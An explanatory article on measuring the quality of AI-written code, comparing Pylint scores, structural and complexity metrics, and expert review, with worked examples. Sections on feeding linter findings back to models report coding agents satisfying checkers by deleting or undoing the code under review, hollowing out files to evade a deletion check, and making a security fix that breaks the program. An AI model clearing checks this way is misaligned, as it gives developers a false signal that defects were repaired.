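# Quality of software repositories written with AI assistance: linter scores, structural measures and expert review compared

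## What code quality means and the three ways to assess it

Code quality means the properties that make software good to use and good to work on. AI now writes much of the code that developers have to judge. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by December 2024 AI wrote 30.1% of the functions (named blocks of instructions) that US contributors added to Python projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. People assess such code in three main ways: they run linters, which report violations of written rules; they compute structural measures, which count things like files, functions and branches; or they ask experienced developers. The results often conflict, partly because the methods measure different properties and partly because studies apply them to different software.

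### Repositories, pull requests and AI tools

A repository contains all the files of a software project and the history of changes to them. Developers save their changes in batches called commits, each with a short message that describes it. To change a project on GitHub, someone usually opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the repository. Other people can then comment on it line by line while automated checks run, as GitHub's *About pull requests* describes. A maintainer, a developer with authority over the repository, accepts the change (merges it) or rejects it.

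An AI assistant suggests or writes code while a person directs the work, for instance by completing the line the person is typing. A coding agent does more of the work alone. A developer gives it a task in plain English, and it searches the repository, edits files, runs the tests and proposes a complete change. The two categories overlap in practice. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, started with completion and chat and added agent features in late 2024, so two studies of "Cursor" from different years may cover different ways of working.

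### Working code and maintainable code

ISO (2023), the international standards body, divides software quality into nine characteristics. Four ideas matter most for AI-written code. Functional correctness means that the code does what someone asked of it. Developers check this mainly with tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the actual and expected results. Maintainability is how effectively and efficiently the people responsible for a product can modify it, according to the definition reproduced by arc42, a software documentation project. Readability is how easily a developer can follow the code on the page. It contributes to maintainability but doesn't guarantee it, because readable code can still need edits in ten places for every new feature. Security is resistance to attack. Clear code that passes its tests can still be insecure, because most tests simulate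 ordinary use.

Researchers don't agree on which of these the word "quality" covers. In *Qualities of Quality*, Champion, Khatri and Hill (2021) examined 75 literature reviews and found five conceptions of quality. Twenty reviews treated it as the absence of warning signs in the code, 19 as maintainability and 18 as a broad mixture. Ten looked for structural features that predict bugs, and eight looked at dependability.

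*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a small task that shows how correct code can still be hard to maintain. Over three steps, an AI system must extend a function called "add", written in the programming language C++, from ordinary whole numbers to two kinds of decimal number and then to very large whole numbers. Of the 23 AI configurations tested, 17 copied the function once for each kind of number. The sums come out right, so every test passes. But each further kind of number needs another copy, and changing how addition works would mean editing all of them. C++ also lets a programmer write one general definition that covers every kind, so that a new kind of number needs no edit.

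Zhu and colleagues wrote a hidden structural check for each of their 21 tasks, and the copies fail the check for this one. Across all tasks, 64 of 483 outcomes (13.3%) passed all the tests but failed the structural check. Four one-line copies are a small nuisance, but copying a two-hundred-line function in the same way would be a real burden. The check also enforces its designers' opinion of good structure.

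Two experiments from 2026 tested whether such habits make later work on the code harder, and their results differ. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, had coding agents carry out a follow-on task on either human or agent code, after checking that both versions passed the same tests. The agents usually did worse on agent code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, also found that agents did worse when they built on their own earlier changes, but this disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and the next task was still unsolved.

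### Linters, structural measures and expert review

Static analysis uses a program to check code without running it. A linter is a static-analysis tool that compares code with a list of rules on errors, style and risky patterns. It prints a message for each violation, such as an unused variable, a line over the length limit or a call to a function that doesn't exist. Pylint, a linter for Python, also computes a score, with a maximum of 10, from the weighted number of messages per statement. A linter can check every line with almost no effort, which makes it attractive for studies of thousands of repositories. However, it has no information about what the program is for, so it doesn't flag a feature that nobody asked for or tidy code that computes the wrong price.

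Structural measures also come from reading code without running it, but they describe its size and shape. They count files, functions, classes (bundles of data with the functions that work on it) and branches (points where a program chooses between courses of action). The best-known measure, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through a piece of code, usually its number of decision points plus one. Such counts show gradual growth that line-by-line rules can miss. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In one code-search tool, a single function reached 117 lines as the agent kept adding cases inside one loop. But a count can't distinguish a sensible division into nine files from an arbitrary one, and a high count may only mean that the problem was hard.

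In expert review, experienced developers read the code and grade it, score it against a rubric (a written list of criteria) or decide whether to merge it. They can judge qualities that linters and structural measures miss, such as whether the code solves the right problem and fits the rest of the project. But they are slow and expensive, overlook bugs, and disagree with one another.

A merge decision is weaker evidence than a grade, because a maintainer can merge a change without studying it. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests written by people together with coding agents had received no comment or review from any person other than their author. This was true of 19.8% of merged pull requests without recognized AI involvement in the same repositories. Gao and colleagues suspect that many of the AI-assisted changes were easy,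 which would make the light review reasonable, but the merge rate would still be weak evidence of quality.

### Validity and reliability

Validity is the extent to which a measure reflects the property it is meant to capture. *Teaching Software Metrology* (Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a researcher who measures quality by counting GitHub stars, which users award to projects they like, and so confuses quality with popularity.

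Tempero and Ralph (2026), in *Making Software Metrics Useful*, offer a stricter test, the representation condition. If a measure ranks one piece of code above another, a direct comparison of the two on the quality in question should give the same order. They imagine someone who notices that rocky gardens are hard to manage and starts grading gardens by the number of rocks. Cyclomatic complexity fails the test similarly. A long, flat list of simple cases, one per country, has many paths but is easy to follow, while a short function with a few deeply nested conditions can be hard to follow. The measure is still a good count of paths, and it correlates with complexity in the everyday sense, so Tempero and Ralph would keep it as one indicator among several, the way psychologists combine survey questions to estimate a trait.

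The validity of rule-based checks is also unresolved. Many automated tools check for code smells, which are warning signs such as duplicated code or an oversized class. Champion and colleagues found that the reviews that weighed the evidence reported only a weak link between smells and poor quality, and sometimes a link in the opposite direction.

Reliability is consistency: would a repeat give the same number? Ralph and colleagues write an observed value as the sum of three parts,

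X = T + e_r + e_s,

where T is the true value, e_r is random error and e_s is systematic error. A coach with a stopwatch presses the button a little early or late each time, which is random error, and the average of many timings largely removes it. A heart-rate monitor that always reads 10 beats too low has a systematic error, and no number of repeats will reveal it.

A linter with the same version and settings gives the same output for the same code every time, so its reliability is close to perfect, but this is no evidence that its output is a valid measure of quality. Human reviewers can judge maintainability directly, but they are less consistent. Two of them may grade the same code differently, which is why careful studies report how far reviewers agree beyond chance. Adding reviewers reduces that kind of error. Expanding a linter study from a thousand files to a million gives a more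 precise estimate of whatever the linter measures, but it doesn't reduce any mismatch between that measure and quality.

### Units of analysis

Tempero and Ralph also ask researchers to name both the property they measure and the thing that has it. In studies of AI-written code, this unit of analysis may be a function, a file, a change (a commit or pull request) or a whole repository. For example, Daniotti and colleagues classified functions, while Gao and colleagues compared pull requests.

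A finding about one unit of code, such as a function, may not hold for another, such as the whole repository. Suppose a coding agent adds a function for reading dates to a repository that already has one. The new function may be flawless and its file neat, but someone would notice the duplication only by looking at the whole repository. Repository totals can also mislead, because the number of linter messages tends to rise as a project grows, even if the new code is no worse than the old.

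Units also become harder to classify over time because people edit what agents write, so a file that started as AI-written may contain both AI and human code a month later. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of pull requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which 45.1% of the merged pull requests were changed further.

### How studies decide that code is AI-written

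The surest way to know that AI wrote the code is to give an AI system a task and keep the output. Zhu and colleagues did this, as did Orlanski and colleagues. However, the researchers set the tasks and no working developer has corrected the result, so the code may differ from what ends up in real projects.

To identify AI-written code in existing repositories, researchers look for traces left by the tools. Some coding agents work under their own accounts, and anything from such an account counts as AI-written, but this method misses most of the activity of certain tools. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) combined several kinds of trace and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in a snapshot from October 2025. A search by account alone found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%.

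Most of the rest carried a commit label, a line the tool adds to the commit message to name itself as co-author. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) relies on such explicit signals and identifies 6,699 repositories with AI-authored commits. But labels are optional. Claude Code lets users replace the text, and Cursor lets them turn it off. Suggestions that a developer accepts while typing leave no label, and neither do AI edits that the developer commits personally, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out.

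The "human" group in such studies therefore contains an unknown amount of AI-written code, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to a media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, but the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits had no AI label, and the available evidence isn't enough to determine who was right.

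Studies of "agent code" can also cover different tools, depending on which trace they use to identify it. Khosravani and Mockus found that OpenAI's Codex was the largest agent by pull requests but almost absent from labelled commits, while the reverse was true of Claude Code.

A classifier is a statistical model that learns from examples to separate AI code from human code, so the code it classifies doesn't need a label. Daniotti and colleagues trained theirs mostly on human functions from 2018, before capable AI models existed. For the AI examples, they used one language model to describe each human function in English and a second to write a function from the description. On new examples, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.964. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random AI example above a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 0.964 result applies to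 complete Python functions from a carefully matched set.

Real commits are harder to classify because they mix generated, edited and human-written lines. Horikawa and colleagues removed the labels from agent commits and tested several detectors, the best of which reached an AUC of 0.859. Agents had made only 5.9% of the test commits, and this low share raises the proportion of false alarms. In a batch of 1,000 commits, 59 would come from agents. The detector would flag about 88, of which only about 29 would be agent commits. Some of the apparent false alarms may be agent work that was never labelled, so the true performance could be somewhat better. Most of the signal came from long commit messages and large changes. Using only the changed code lowered the AUC to 0.716.

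The last method uses the date a project adopted a tool, which avoids attributing individual lines. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) dates adoption from the first commit that touched a Cursor configuration file, and compares 806 adopting repositories with 1,380 similar ones that had not adopted Cursor. This suits questions about whole repositories, but it can't show which code the AI wrote, and the comparison projects may have been using other AI tools. A configuration file is also imperfect evidence of use. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude commits in only 63.6% of the projects that had Claude configuration files.

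The date of the human code matters whatever the assessment method. Horikawa and colleagues found that between 2020 and 2026, commits without AI labels also came to have longer messages and more changed lines per file. Some of the difference between new AI code and old human code will therefore reflect this change over time.

### An invented example: one booking program in two versions

Two hypothetical versions of a small booking program accept the same requests and return the same results, so they pass and fail the same tests of behaviour. In the table, a statement is a single instruction.

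| Invented example | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 1 | 9 |
| Classes | 0 | 7 |
| Functions | 4 | 31 |
| Statements | 120 | 300 |
| Linter messages | 30 | 30 |
| Messages that report errors | 0 | 0 |

One developer might prefer Version A because the program is short and sits in a single file. Another might prefer Version B because adding a new cancellation rule would mean editing only one small file out of nine. The second reason holds only if the nine files divide the work sensibly, and someone would have to read them to find out.

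## Linter messages and the Pylint score

The two versions of the booking program have 30 linter messages each, but Pylint would give Version A a score of 7.5 and Version B a score of 9.0. The gap comes from how Pylint calculates the score. Installing a package or editing a settings file can also move a score by several points without any change to the code.

### How a linter finds a problem

Pylint first parses each file, turning its text into a syntax tree. The tree for "total = price * 2" has an assignment at the top and, below it, the name "total" and a multiplication. Pylint's *How to Write a Checker* explains that some rules check the raw text, some check the list of individual words and symbols, and others check the tree. A rule about line length needs only the raw text, but a rule about code that can never run because it follows a "return" instruction is easier to apply to the tree.

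Many rules also depend on what a name refers to. Pylint works this out with a library called astroid, which infers values without running the program. In an example from its documentation, astroid infers that a function that adds two numbers returns 5 when called with 2 and 3. Pylint can similarly trace a variable to its class and check whether that class has the method the code calls. When a rule finds a violation, Pylint prints a message with the location, a code such as C0301 and a short explanation.

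According to Pylint's *Pre-commit integration*, the linter should analyse a whole project at once, because it can fail to infer a value's type when it has only some of the files, and its results can change with the set of files. A study that runs Pylint only on the files an AI system edited may therefore get different messages for those files than it would from running Pylint on the full repository.

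### Message categories and the formula

Pylint sorts its messages into categories, which have different weights in the score. In the last row of the table, the term "docstring" means a short description at the top of a file, class or function.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | Pylint could not finish the check | Pylint fails while analysing a file | Score becomes 0 |
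| Error | Probable bug | The code calls a method that doesn't exist | 5 penalty points |
| Warning | Python-specific problem | The code runs a piece of text as a program ("eval") | 1 penalty point |
| Refactor | Code that probably needs restructuring | A function takes more than five arguments | 1 penalty point |
| Convention | Breach of a coding standard | A function has no docstring | 1 penalty point |

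A sixth category, for information, doesn't affect the score. Pylint's *Standard Checkers* gives the default formula, which in ordinary notation is

score = max(0, 10 − 10 × (5E + W + R + C) / S),

where E, W, R and C are the numbers of error, warning, refactor and convention messages and S is the number of statements. A single fatal message sets the score to 0 whatever the rest of the code is like. That can be unfair to the code. Klocwork's *PY3.F0001*, a page adapted from Pylint's guide, describes one fatal message as an internal Pylint problem that calls for no change by the user.

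Pylint scores could be negative before version 2.13.0 set a minimum of 0. A project with an older configuration file may need to update the formula by hand, according to Pylint's list of common questions. The formula in an older Pylint manual also doesn't treat fatal messages differently from other messages. Two published scores may therefore come from different formulas.

For the booking program, with 30 messages and no errors, the formula gives

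Version A: 10 − 10 × 30/120 = 7.5
Version B: 10 − 10 × 30/300 = 9.0.

Version B gets the higher score because it has 180 more statements but no additional messages. New code raises the score whenever it has fewer penalty points per statement than the existing code. Conversely, if a developer deleted 100 unnecessary, message-free statements from Version B, the score would fall from 9.0 to 8.5, although most developers would call the deletion an improvement. Some adjustment for size is still necessary, but this one favours whichever author writes more code for the same job, which is a problem when comparing AI systems with people or with each other.

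Very small files get extreme scores. In Pylint's own sample output, a single convention message lowers a file's score to 5.0, so the file must have only two statements. Averaging scores over files magnifies the effect. Suppose a repository contains a clean file of 100 statements and a two-statement file with one convention message. The files score 10 and 5, for an average of 7.5, but Pylint would score them together at 9.9. A study should state whether it reports the average of the file scores or the score for all files together.

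### Missing packages counted as errors

Errors carry the most weight, and some of the most common ones are often false alarms. Most programs import packages, which are collections of other people's code that a developer installs separately. Pylint reports an error if an imported package is missing from the machine it runs on. Pylint's *import-error / E0401* lists two possible causes, a package that isn't installed and a typing mistake. A package name that was misspelled or made up by an AI system would stop the program from working, but an uninstalled package is a problem with the machine's setup rather than the code. Pylint gives each of these errors the same weight of five, so four uninstalled packages would lower Version A's score from 7.5 to 5.8.

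Installing a repository's packages before running Pylint prevents some false errors, but it takes work and doesn't prevent them all. Van Oort, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *The Prevalence of Code Smells in Machine Learning projects*, ran Pylint on 74 whole repositories after installing their packages. They had to generate, write or repair the file that lists what to install for 32 of the repositories. Pylint still reported at least one error in every repository.

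Two messages made up about 80% of these errors. One reports an import that Pylint can't resolve, and the other reports code that uses something a package or class doesn't contain. Some of the import errors were justified, since one project had left at least four packages off its dependency list. But Pylint also failed to find files in the same repository. In the projects that van Oort and colleagues inspected by hand, most errors of the second kind were false alarms about PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Pylint has trouble inspecting libraries partly written in C. Under the current formula, the two messages would account for about 22% of all penalty points in the dataset.

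The study used Pylint 2.6.0, and later versions have fixed some false alarms, but researchers still work around the problem. *Comparing ML-Specific and General Python Code Smells Across Project Characteristics* (2026) drops all messages about imports, on the grounds that Pylint can't check them reliably without the packages installed. This is reasonable for code that people have already been running, but in new AI output it also hides imports of packages that don't exist.

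### Docstrings, settings and formatting

By default, Pylint reports a missing docstring in every non-empty file and in almost every class and function, however short, unless the name begins with an underscore. Code split into many small pieces can therefore get more of these messages. Suppose neither version of the booking program had any docstrings, none of the exemptions applied and Pylint reported no other problems. Version A would get 5 messages, for its one file and four functions, and score 9.6. Version B would get 47, for nine files, seven classes and 31 functions, and score 8.4, reversing the earlier ranking.

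Researchers disagree about whether to count these messages. Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, excluded them as minor, and *Comparing ML-Specific and General Python Code Smells Across Project Characteristics* left them out along with most rules on style. Other studies keep them all, so "Pylint messages per project" can mean quite different things in two papers.

Projects make such choices too, in a configuration file. They can switch off a rule or a whole category, skip certain files, raise the limits on line length (100 characters) or branches in a function (12), or replace the scoring formula. If the owners of Version A switched off the rules behind 20 of its 30 messages, its score would rise from 7.5 to 9.2. Developers can also silence a single message with a comment in the code. *Quieting the Static* (2023), a study of Java projects, found that configuration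 files usually cover larger groups of warnings than markers in the code do.

Teams often have good reasons to change Pylint's default settings. Several repositories from the AI company DeepMind use two-space indentation, as one of Google's style guides prescribes, while Pylint's default is four spaces. These repositories produced most of the nearly 20,000 indentation warnings that van Oort and colleagues counted. Running every repository with the default settings therefore lowers some teams' scores for a harmless house style, but using each team's own settings measures the repositories against different standards. For comparisons, one shared configuration with the layout rules switched off seems the better compromise.

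Layout rules also matter because they are easy to satisfy. An automatic formatter such as Black rewrites the spacing and line breaks of Python code without changing what it does. In van Oort and colleagues' data, three layout messages (wrong indentation, long lines and trailing spaces) made up about a quarter of everything Pylint reported. A formatter would remove most of them in seconds without changing the number of statements, so the score would go up. Messages per line of code, another common measure, can change even if the formatter removes no messages, since it may spread one statement over several lines.

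### A serious bug among many small messages

The weights reflect Pylint's categories, which are only a rough guide to harm. Python's `eval` function runs a piece of text as code, so if the text comes from a stranger, that person may be able to take control of the program. Pylint classifies the use of `eval` as a warning, which lowers the score by the same amount as a missing docstring. The penalty is also the same for using a list as a function's default argument, even though the list keeps its contents from one call to the next and can silently produce wrong results.

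An error lowers the score more than a style message does, but the difference is small in a large project. In a repository with 10,000 statements, one error lowers the score by 0.005, and shortening five long lines makes up for it. Pylint's "fail-on" option addresses this problem by making the check fail whenever a chosen message appears, even if the score is above the required threshold. A research paper can similarly report errors separately instead of giving only the combined score.

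### Other linters and their false alarms

Four other tools appear often in studies of AI-written code. ESLint checks JavaScript and TypeScript, the main languages of interactive web pages. PMD mainly checks Java for problems such as unused variables and empty error handlers. Semgrep searches code in many languages for suspicious patterns, and researchers use it mostly to look for security weaknesses. SonarQube applies rules on reliability, maintainability and security, calculates size and complexity, and estimates how long the problems it finds would take to fix.

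A linter's precision is the share of its messages that are correct. In *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools*, Lenarduzzi, Lujan and colleagues (2021) ran the tools on existing Java projects and checked about 380 warnings from each by hand. Precision was 52% for PMD and 18% for SonarQube. The projects came from a 2013 collection and the SonarQube version is now old, so current figures may be better.

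Checkstyle, a tool for layout and style, had the highest precision, 86%, because its rules are simple. Its indentation rule alone produced almost four million messages, and these are rarely false, though they are also rarely important. For other rules, it can be hard to decide what counts as a false positive. PMD requires certain class names to contain the word "Abstract", and Lenarduzzi and colleagues marked this message as wrong where a project's guidelines specified different names. By that standard, many of Pylint's messages about two-space indentation would also be false positives.

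Hasan and colleagues cite a much higher true positive rate for Semgrep, 80.49%, but that figure comes from a different study, so it doesn't show that Semgrep is more than four times as precise as SonarQube.

Linters also miss problems. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in pull requests to ten open-source projects and ran nine free tools on them, including Pylint and the four above. Together the tools found 8. Most of the defects broke rules particular to one project, such as a ban on printing to the screen from a certain part of the program, and Wynter ran the tools without project-specific rules. A checker for such rules, sold by Wynter's company, found all 31. This is good evidence that general linters miss violations of local rules, but the share of defects they miss in ordinary work could be very different.

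### What to hold constant in a comparison

A researcher comparing two repositories by Pylint score has to use the same Pylint version, formula, rules and limits for both. The Python version also matters, because by default Pylint adapts some checks to the version that runs it. Each repository needs its own packages installed, and Pylint should analyse all of the repository's files in one run.

The choice of files can affect the results as much as any setting. The largest project in van Oort and colleagues' dataset contained several copies of other people's libraries, so its score partly reflects code its developers didn't write. Another project produced 13,917 of the 26,307 cases of the most frequent message, mostly because a few lines imported everything from a file whether or not the program used it. One unusual repository can therefore dominate a total, but it has much less effect on a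 median, which van Oort and colleagues use as their main average for messages per project. A careful comparison would exclude copied and machine-generated files, treat tests the same way on both sides, and publish the number of statements and the messages in each category next to the score.

Comparing a repository with itself avoids some of these difficulties. Hasan and colleagues ran Pylint on whole repositories before and after 4,762 pull requests by coding agents, all closed without comments. The number of messages stayed the same in 59.7% of cases, rose in 30.6% and fell in 9.7%. The project's habits are the same before and after, so they can't explain the difference. But the count tends to rise when a change adds code. OpenAI's Codex also made about 96% of these pull requests, so the figures are mainly about one agent.

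Individual Pylint messages are hard to match between two versions of a file. Hasan and colleagues found that 93.3% of the accepted Codex pull requests introduced a duplicate-code message and 93.1% fixed one, and they consider the similarity a coincidence. A simpler explanation may be that Pylint's duplicate-code message includes the positions of the matching lines. If an agent adds a line above the duplicated code, those positions shift, and a comparison of the messages' full text would count the same duplicate as both fixed and newly introduced.

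### Giving the messages back to the AI

In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) tested whether linter messages describe problems precisely enough for an AI system to fix them. They sent 470 requests for short Python programs to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and checked the results with Pylint and with Bandit, a linter for security problems. Then they marked the problems at the relevant lines, asked the model for a corrected program and repeated this up to ten times.

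The procedure kept a new version only if it was at least as good as the previous one by the researchers' own measure. They gave each security problem 10 to 30 penalty points, depending on severity, and each Pylint message 3 points. A program that failed its tests could never replace one that passed. If both failed, the procedure kept the one with fewer penalty points.

The researchers also varied how many problems the model received at a time. These results are for when it received all of them at once.

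| Share of programs with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one Bandit security finding | 44.7% | 14.3% |
| At least one Pylint convention message | 84.2% | 12.3% |
| At least one Pylint warning | 54.6% | 10.8% |
| At least one Pylint refactor message | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| At least one Pylint error | 20.4% | 14.5% |
| All tests passed | 38.2% | 47.8% |

Convention messages fell most and errors least. For example, the model resolved 83% to 89% of the messages about missing docstrings across all the experiments, while failed imports were the second most common problem left at the end. If the packages were missing from the test machine, the model could have cleared the import messages only by rewriting the program to avoid those packages. The corrections also introduced 189 syntax errors, and about 5% of the rounds introduced a new security problem.

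The improvement in tests can't be attributed to the linter messages alone, because the model also received details of the tests it had failed. Some of the security improvement might also have occurred without the messages. Blyth and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on the same requests in which GPT-4's rate of insecure programs fell from 40.2% to 7.4% with Bandit's findings and to 25.1% with direct requests alone.

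### Whether a score that rises on request still measures quality

In the loop, Pylint and Bandit produced both the feedback that guided revisions and the results used to judge them. A revision could therefore remove a message without fixing the problem behind it, as seems to have happened in one of Blyth and colleagues' examples. A program counts the rows in a database table, and Bandit flags it because the table's name goes directly into the database command, where an attacker could insert other commands. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder, the standard remedy, and Blyth and colleagues list the security problem as resolved. But SQLite, the database in the example, doesn't accept a placeholder for a table name, so the new command always fails, and the program prints an error and returns no count.

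The tests should catch such a mistake in a program that worked before. But about 62% of the programs failed their tests at the start, and for those the procedure would accept a broken correction as long as it reduced the penalty points.

Newer models sometimes get rid of problems in a more drastic way, by undoing the change that contains them. In Wynter's experiment, Claude Code worked on pull requests that each added a small feature and contained planted defects. Given the checker's findings, the mid-size model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, eliminated the defects in 97% of 125 runs. It repaired them in 74% of runs, and in the other 23% it deleted a file that the pull request had added or otherwise undid the change. When the checker also reported deleted files, this happened in only 2 runs. Some agents still got around that check by keeping the file and removing the offending behaviour from inside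 it.

Many of the removed defects are real, which is a good reply to these worries. GPT-4o fixed every case of a network request without a time limit, a fault that can leave a program waiting forever. In Wynter's study, giving models the findings and the deletion check raised the share of runs with a genuine repair that also compiled and kept the feature from 46% to 90% for Sonnet 5.5, and from 45% to 93% for the larger Claude Fable 5.1. Companies also use linter messages in this way. *WhatsCode* (2025) describes a system at WhatsApp whose stated goal is to reduce the number of reported lint issues. The system sends a language model each issue with 10 to 20 lines of code on either side, and people review the changes before they enter the project.

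A Pylint score is evidence about the problems Pylint checks for, but people usually want to use it to judge more than those. If a developer writes code without looking at Pylint and gets very few messages, that may be a sign of general care, and a reader might reasonably expect the rest of the work to be careful too. If an AI system has revised the code until the messages stop, the same score is much weaker evidence about anything Pylint doesn't check.

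A checker can lead an agent to stop too early. In one of Wynter's pull requests, a change had broken four calls to a function, but the checker reported only one. In four of five runs, the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, fixed only that call. Without the checker, it fixed all four in every run.

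## Counts of files, classes and functions, and measures of complexity

Version B of the booking program has nine files and 31 functions, while Version A has one file and four functions. These parts are easy to count, but deciding whether a higher count is better or worse is much harder. Formulas that combine several counts into one quality score haven't solved that problem.

### What the counts record

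Tools differ in what they count as a class, a function or a line of code. SonarQube's class count includes related constructs such as interfaces, and its function count for Java ignores methods in anonymous classes, according to Sonar's manual page *Understanding measures and metrics*. SonarQube counts a line of code only if it contains something other than spaces and comments, while Microsoft's Visual Studio includes blank lines in its count of source lines.

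Whether a higher or lower count of files, classes or functions is better depends on the code. Version B's nine files might separate payments from e-mail, or they might add needless layers that pass each request along, so that anyone tracing a booking has to open six files to find the one that handles it. Version A's single file might be a simple program that didn't need dividing, or it might be badly organized.

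Averages describe the shape a little better.

| Invented example | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Statements per file | 120 | 33 |
| Statements per function | 30 | 10 |

Version B's functions are shorter, and a short function is usually easier to understand by itself, but a developer also has to know how the 31 functions fit together. An average of 10 statements could mean 31 functions of about 10 statements each, or 30 functions of five statements and one of 150. The long function is the one that needs attention, and it can't be seen from the average. A study that reported only average function length could likewise miss the 117-line function that Orlanski and colleagues found in an agent's code-search tool.

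### Cyclomatic complexity

Thomas McCabe introduced cyclomatic complexity, the number of decision points plus one, in 1976 to help programmers write code that is easy to test and maintain. This invented Python function works out a cancellation fee:

```
def cancellation_fee(days_left, is_member):
    if days_left > 7:
        return 0
    if is_member and days_left > 2:
        return 5
    return 20
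```

This function scores 4 under the rules in *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the manual for Radon, a tool that measures Python code. The score starts at 1 and rises by 1 for each of the two "if"s and 1 for the "and". A tester would also want to try four situations: more than seven days left, a non-member with seven or fewer, a member with three to seven, and a member with two or fewer. A tool that ignored the "and" would score the function 3, so complexity figures from different tools aren't always comparable.

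Radon also adds 1 for every "assert", an instruction that stops the program if a condition is false. Python tests often consist largely of asserts, so a test function with ten of them and no branches would score 11. An AI system that adds thorough tests can therefore raise a repository's total complexity, unless the researcher excludes the test files.

Totals also depend on how developers divide the code. SonarQube basically adds up the scores of all the functions, and every function scores at least 1. Suppose both versions of the booking program contain the same 40 decision points. Version A would have a total complexity of 44 and Version B a total of 71, only because Version B has 27 more functions. The average per function would be 11 for Version A and 2.3 for Version B, so Version A would have the better total but the worse average.

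### Cognitive complexity, duplication and coupling

Tempero and Ralph objected that cyclomatic complexity gives a high score to a long list of simple cases, even though such a list is easy to follow. Sonar designed another measure, cognitive complexity, to deal with this. Campbell explains in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* that the score rises when something interrupts the top-to-bottom flow of the code, and rises more when one interruption is inside another. Shorthand that condenses several lines into one readable line adds nothing to the score.

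Campbell compares two functions that both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4 but differ in cognitive complexity. One turns a number into a word by choosing among three cases, and the whole choice adds 1 to its score. The other sums prime numbers. Its outer loop adds 1, the loop inside that adds 2, the condition inside both adds 3, and a jump back to the outer loop adds 1, for a total of 7. Functions with no branches score 0, so Version B's additional functions wouldn't by themselves raise its total.

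Some evidence suggests that cognitive complexity reflects how hard code is to understand. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) pooled about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets from earlier studies and found that the score correlated with the time people needed to understand the code and with their ratings of how understandable it was. However, a snippet is far smaller than a repository, and cognitive complexity measures only control flow, so it does not account for misleading names or dependencies between files.

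Duplication measures detect repeated text. In most languages other than Java, SonarQube reports a duplicate when at least 100 consecutive tokens (words and symbols) match, spread over at least ten lines. In Java it requires ten consecutive matching statements. The duplicated-lines density is the percentage of all lines that are in duplicates. These thresholds prevent many trivial reports, but they also exclude the one-line copies of "add" that failed the structural check in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

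Code that does the same job in slightly different words is also hard to detect. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) describes two functions in one project, one in the main code and one in the tests, that look up a workspace's identifier in the same way but check for errors in a different order. Such a difference can break the matching text into pieces too short for SonarQube to count as duplicates.

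Coupling is the extent to which parts of a program depend on each other. Microsoft's version counts the different classes that a class uses, for example by calling their functions or storing their data. High coupling makes a class hard to reuse or change alone. This measure suits programs built from classes. Version A has no classes of its own, so there is no coupling between them, but its four functions might all alter the same list of bookings. A developer who changed one function would then have to check the other three.

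### The Maintainability Index

The Maintainability Index (MI) combines volume, complexity and length into one number, with higher values meaning code that is easier to maintain. The classic formula is

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln(L),

where ln is the natural logarithm, V is the Halstead volume, G is cyclomatic complexity and L is the number of lines of code.

Halstead volume measures how much a reader has to take in. It is calculated from operators, such as "=" and "*", and operands, the names and values they work on. If N is the total number of both and η is the number of different ones, then the volume is V = N log₂(η). The instruction "total = price * 2" has two operators and three operands, all different, so V = 5 × log₂(5), or about 11.6.

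For code with V = 1,000, G = 10 and L = 100, the index is

171 − 35.9 − 2.3 − 74.6 = 58.2.

Most tools now report the maintainability index on a scale from 0 to 100. Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007) explains that the original scale had a maximum of 171 and no minimum, and that differences below zero weren't useful because all such code was clearly hard to maintain. Microsoft therefore set negative values to 0 and multiplied the rest by 100/171, which turns 58.2 into 34.0.

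Length affects the result much more than complexity does. If the code in this example is one function, removing all nine of its decision points would raise the original index by about 2.1 points. Deleting 12 of its 100 lines would have the same effect, even if the volume did not change.

Some versions also raise the score for comments. The Software Engineering Institute, an American research centre, promoted a version that adds 50 sin(√(2.4C)), where C is the percentage of comment lines, and Radon includes this term in its rescaled index. Radon first converts C to radians, treating the percentage as an angle in degrees. If comments made up 1% of the lines in the example, the rescaled score would rise by 5.9 points, and at 20% it would rise from 34.0 to 57.2. The formula counts a helpful comment the same as one that repeats the code below it, so an AI system that comments heavily could get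 a much higher score for otherwise identical code.

Radon's documentation isn't consistent about L either. The page with the formula defines it as source lines, but Radon's guide for programmers lists logical lines, each of which contains exactly one statement. Spreading one long statement over five lines raises the number of source lines but not the number of logical lines. The page with the formula also calls the index "still a very experimental metric" and says it should be taken less seriously than Radon's other measures.

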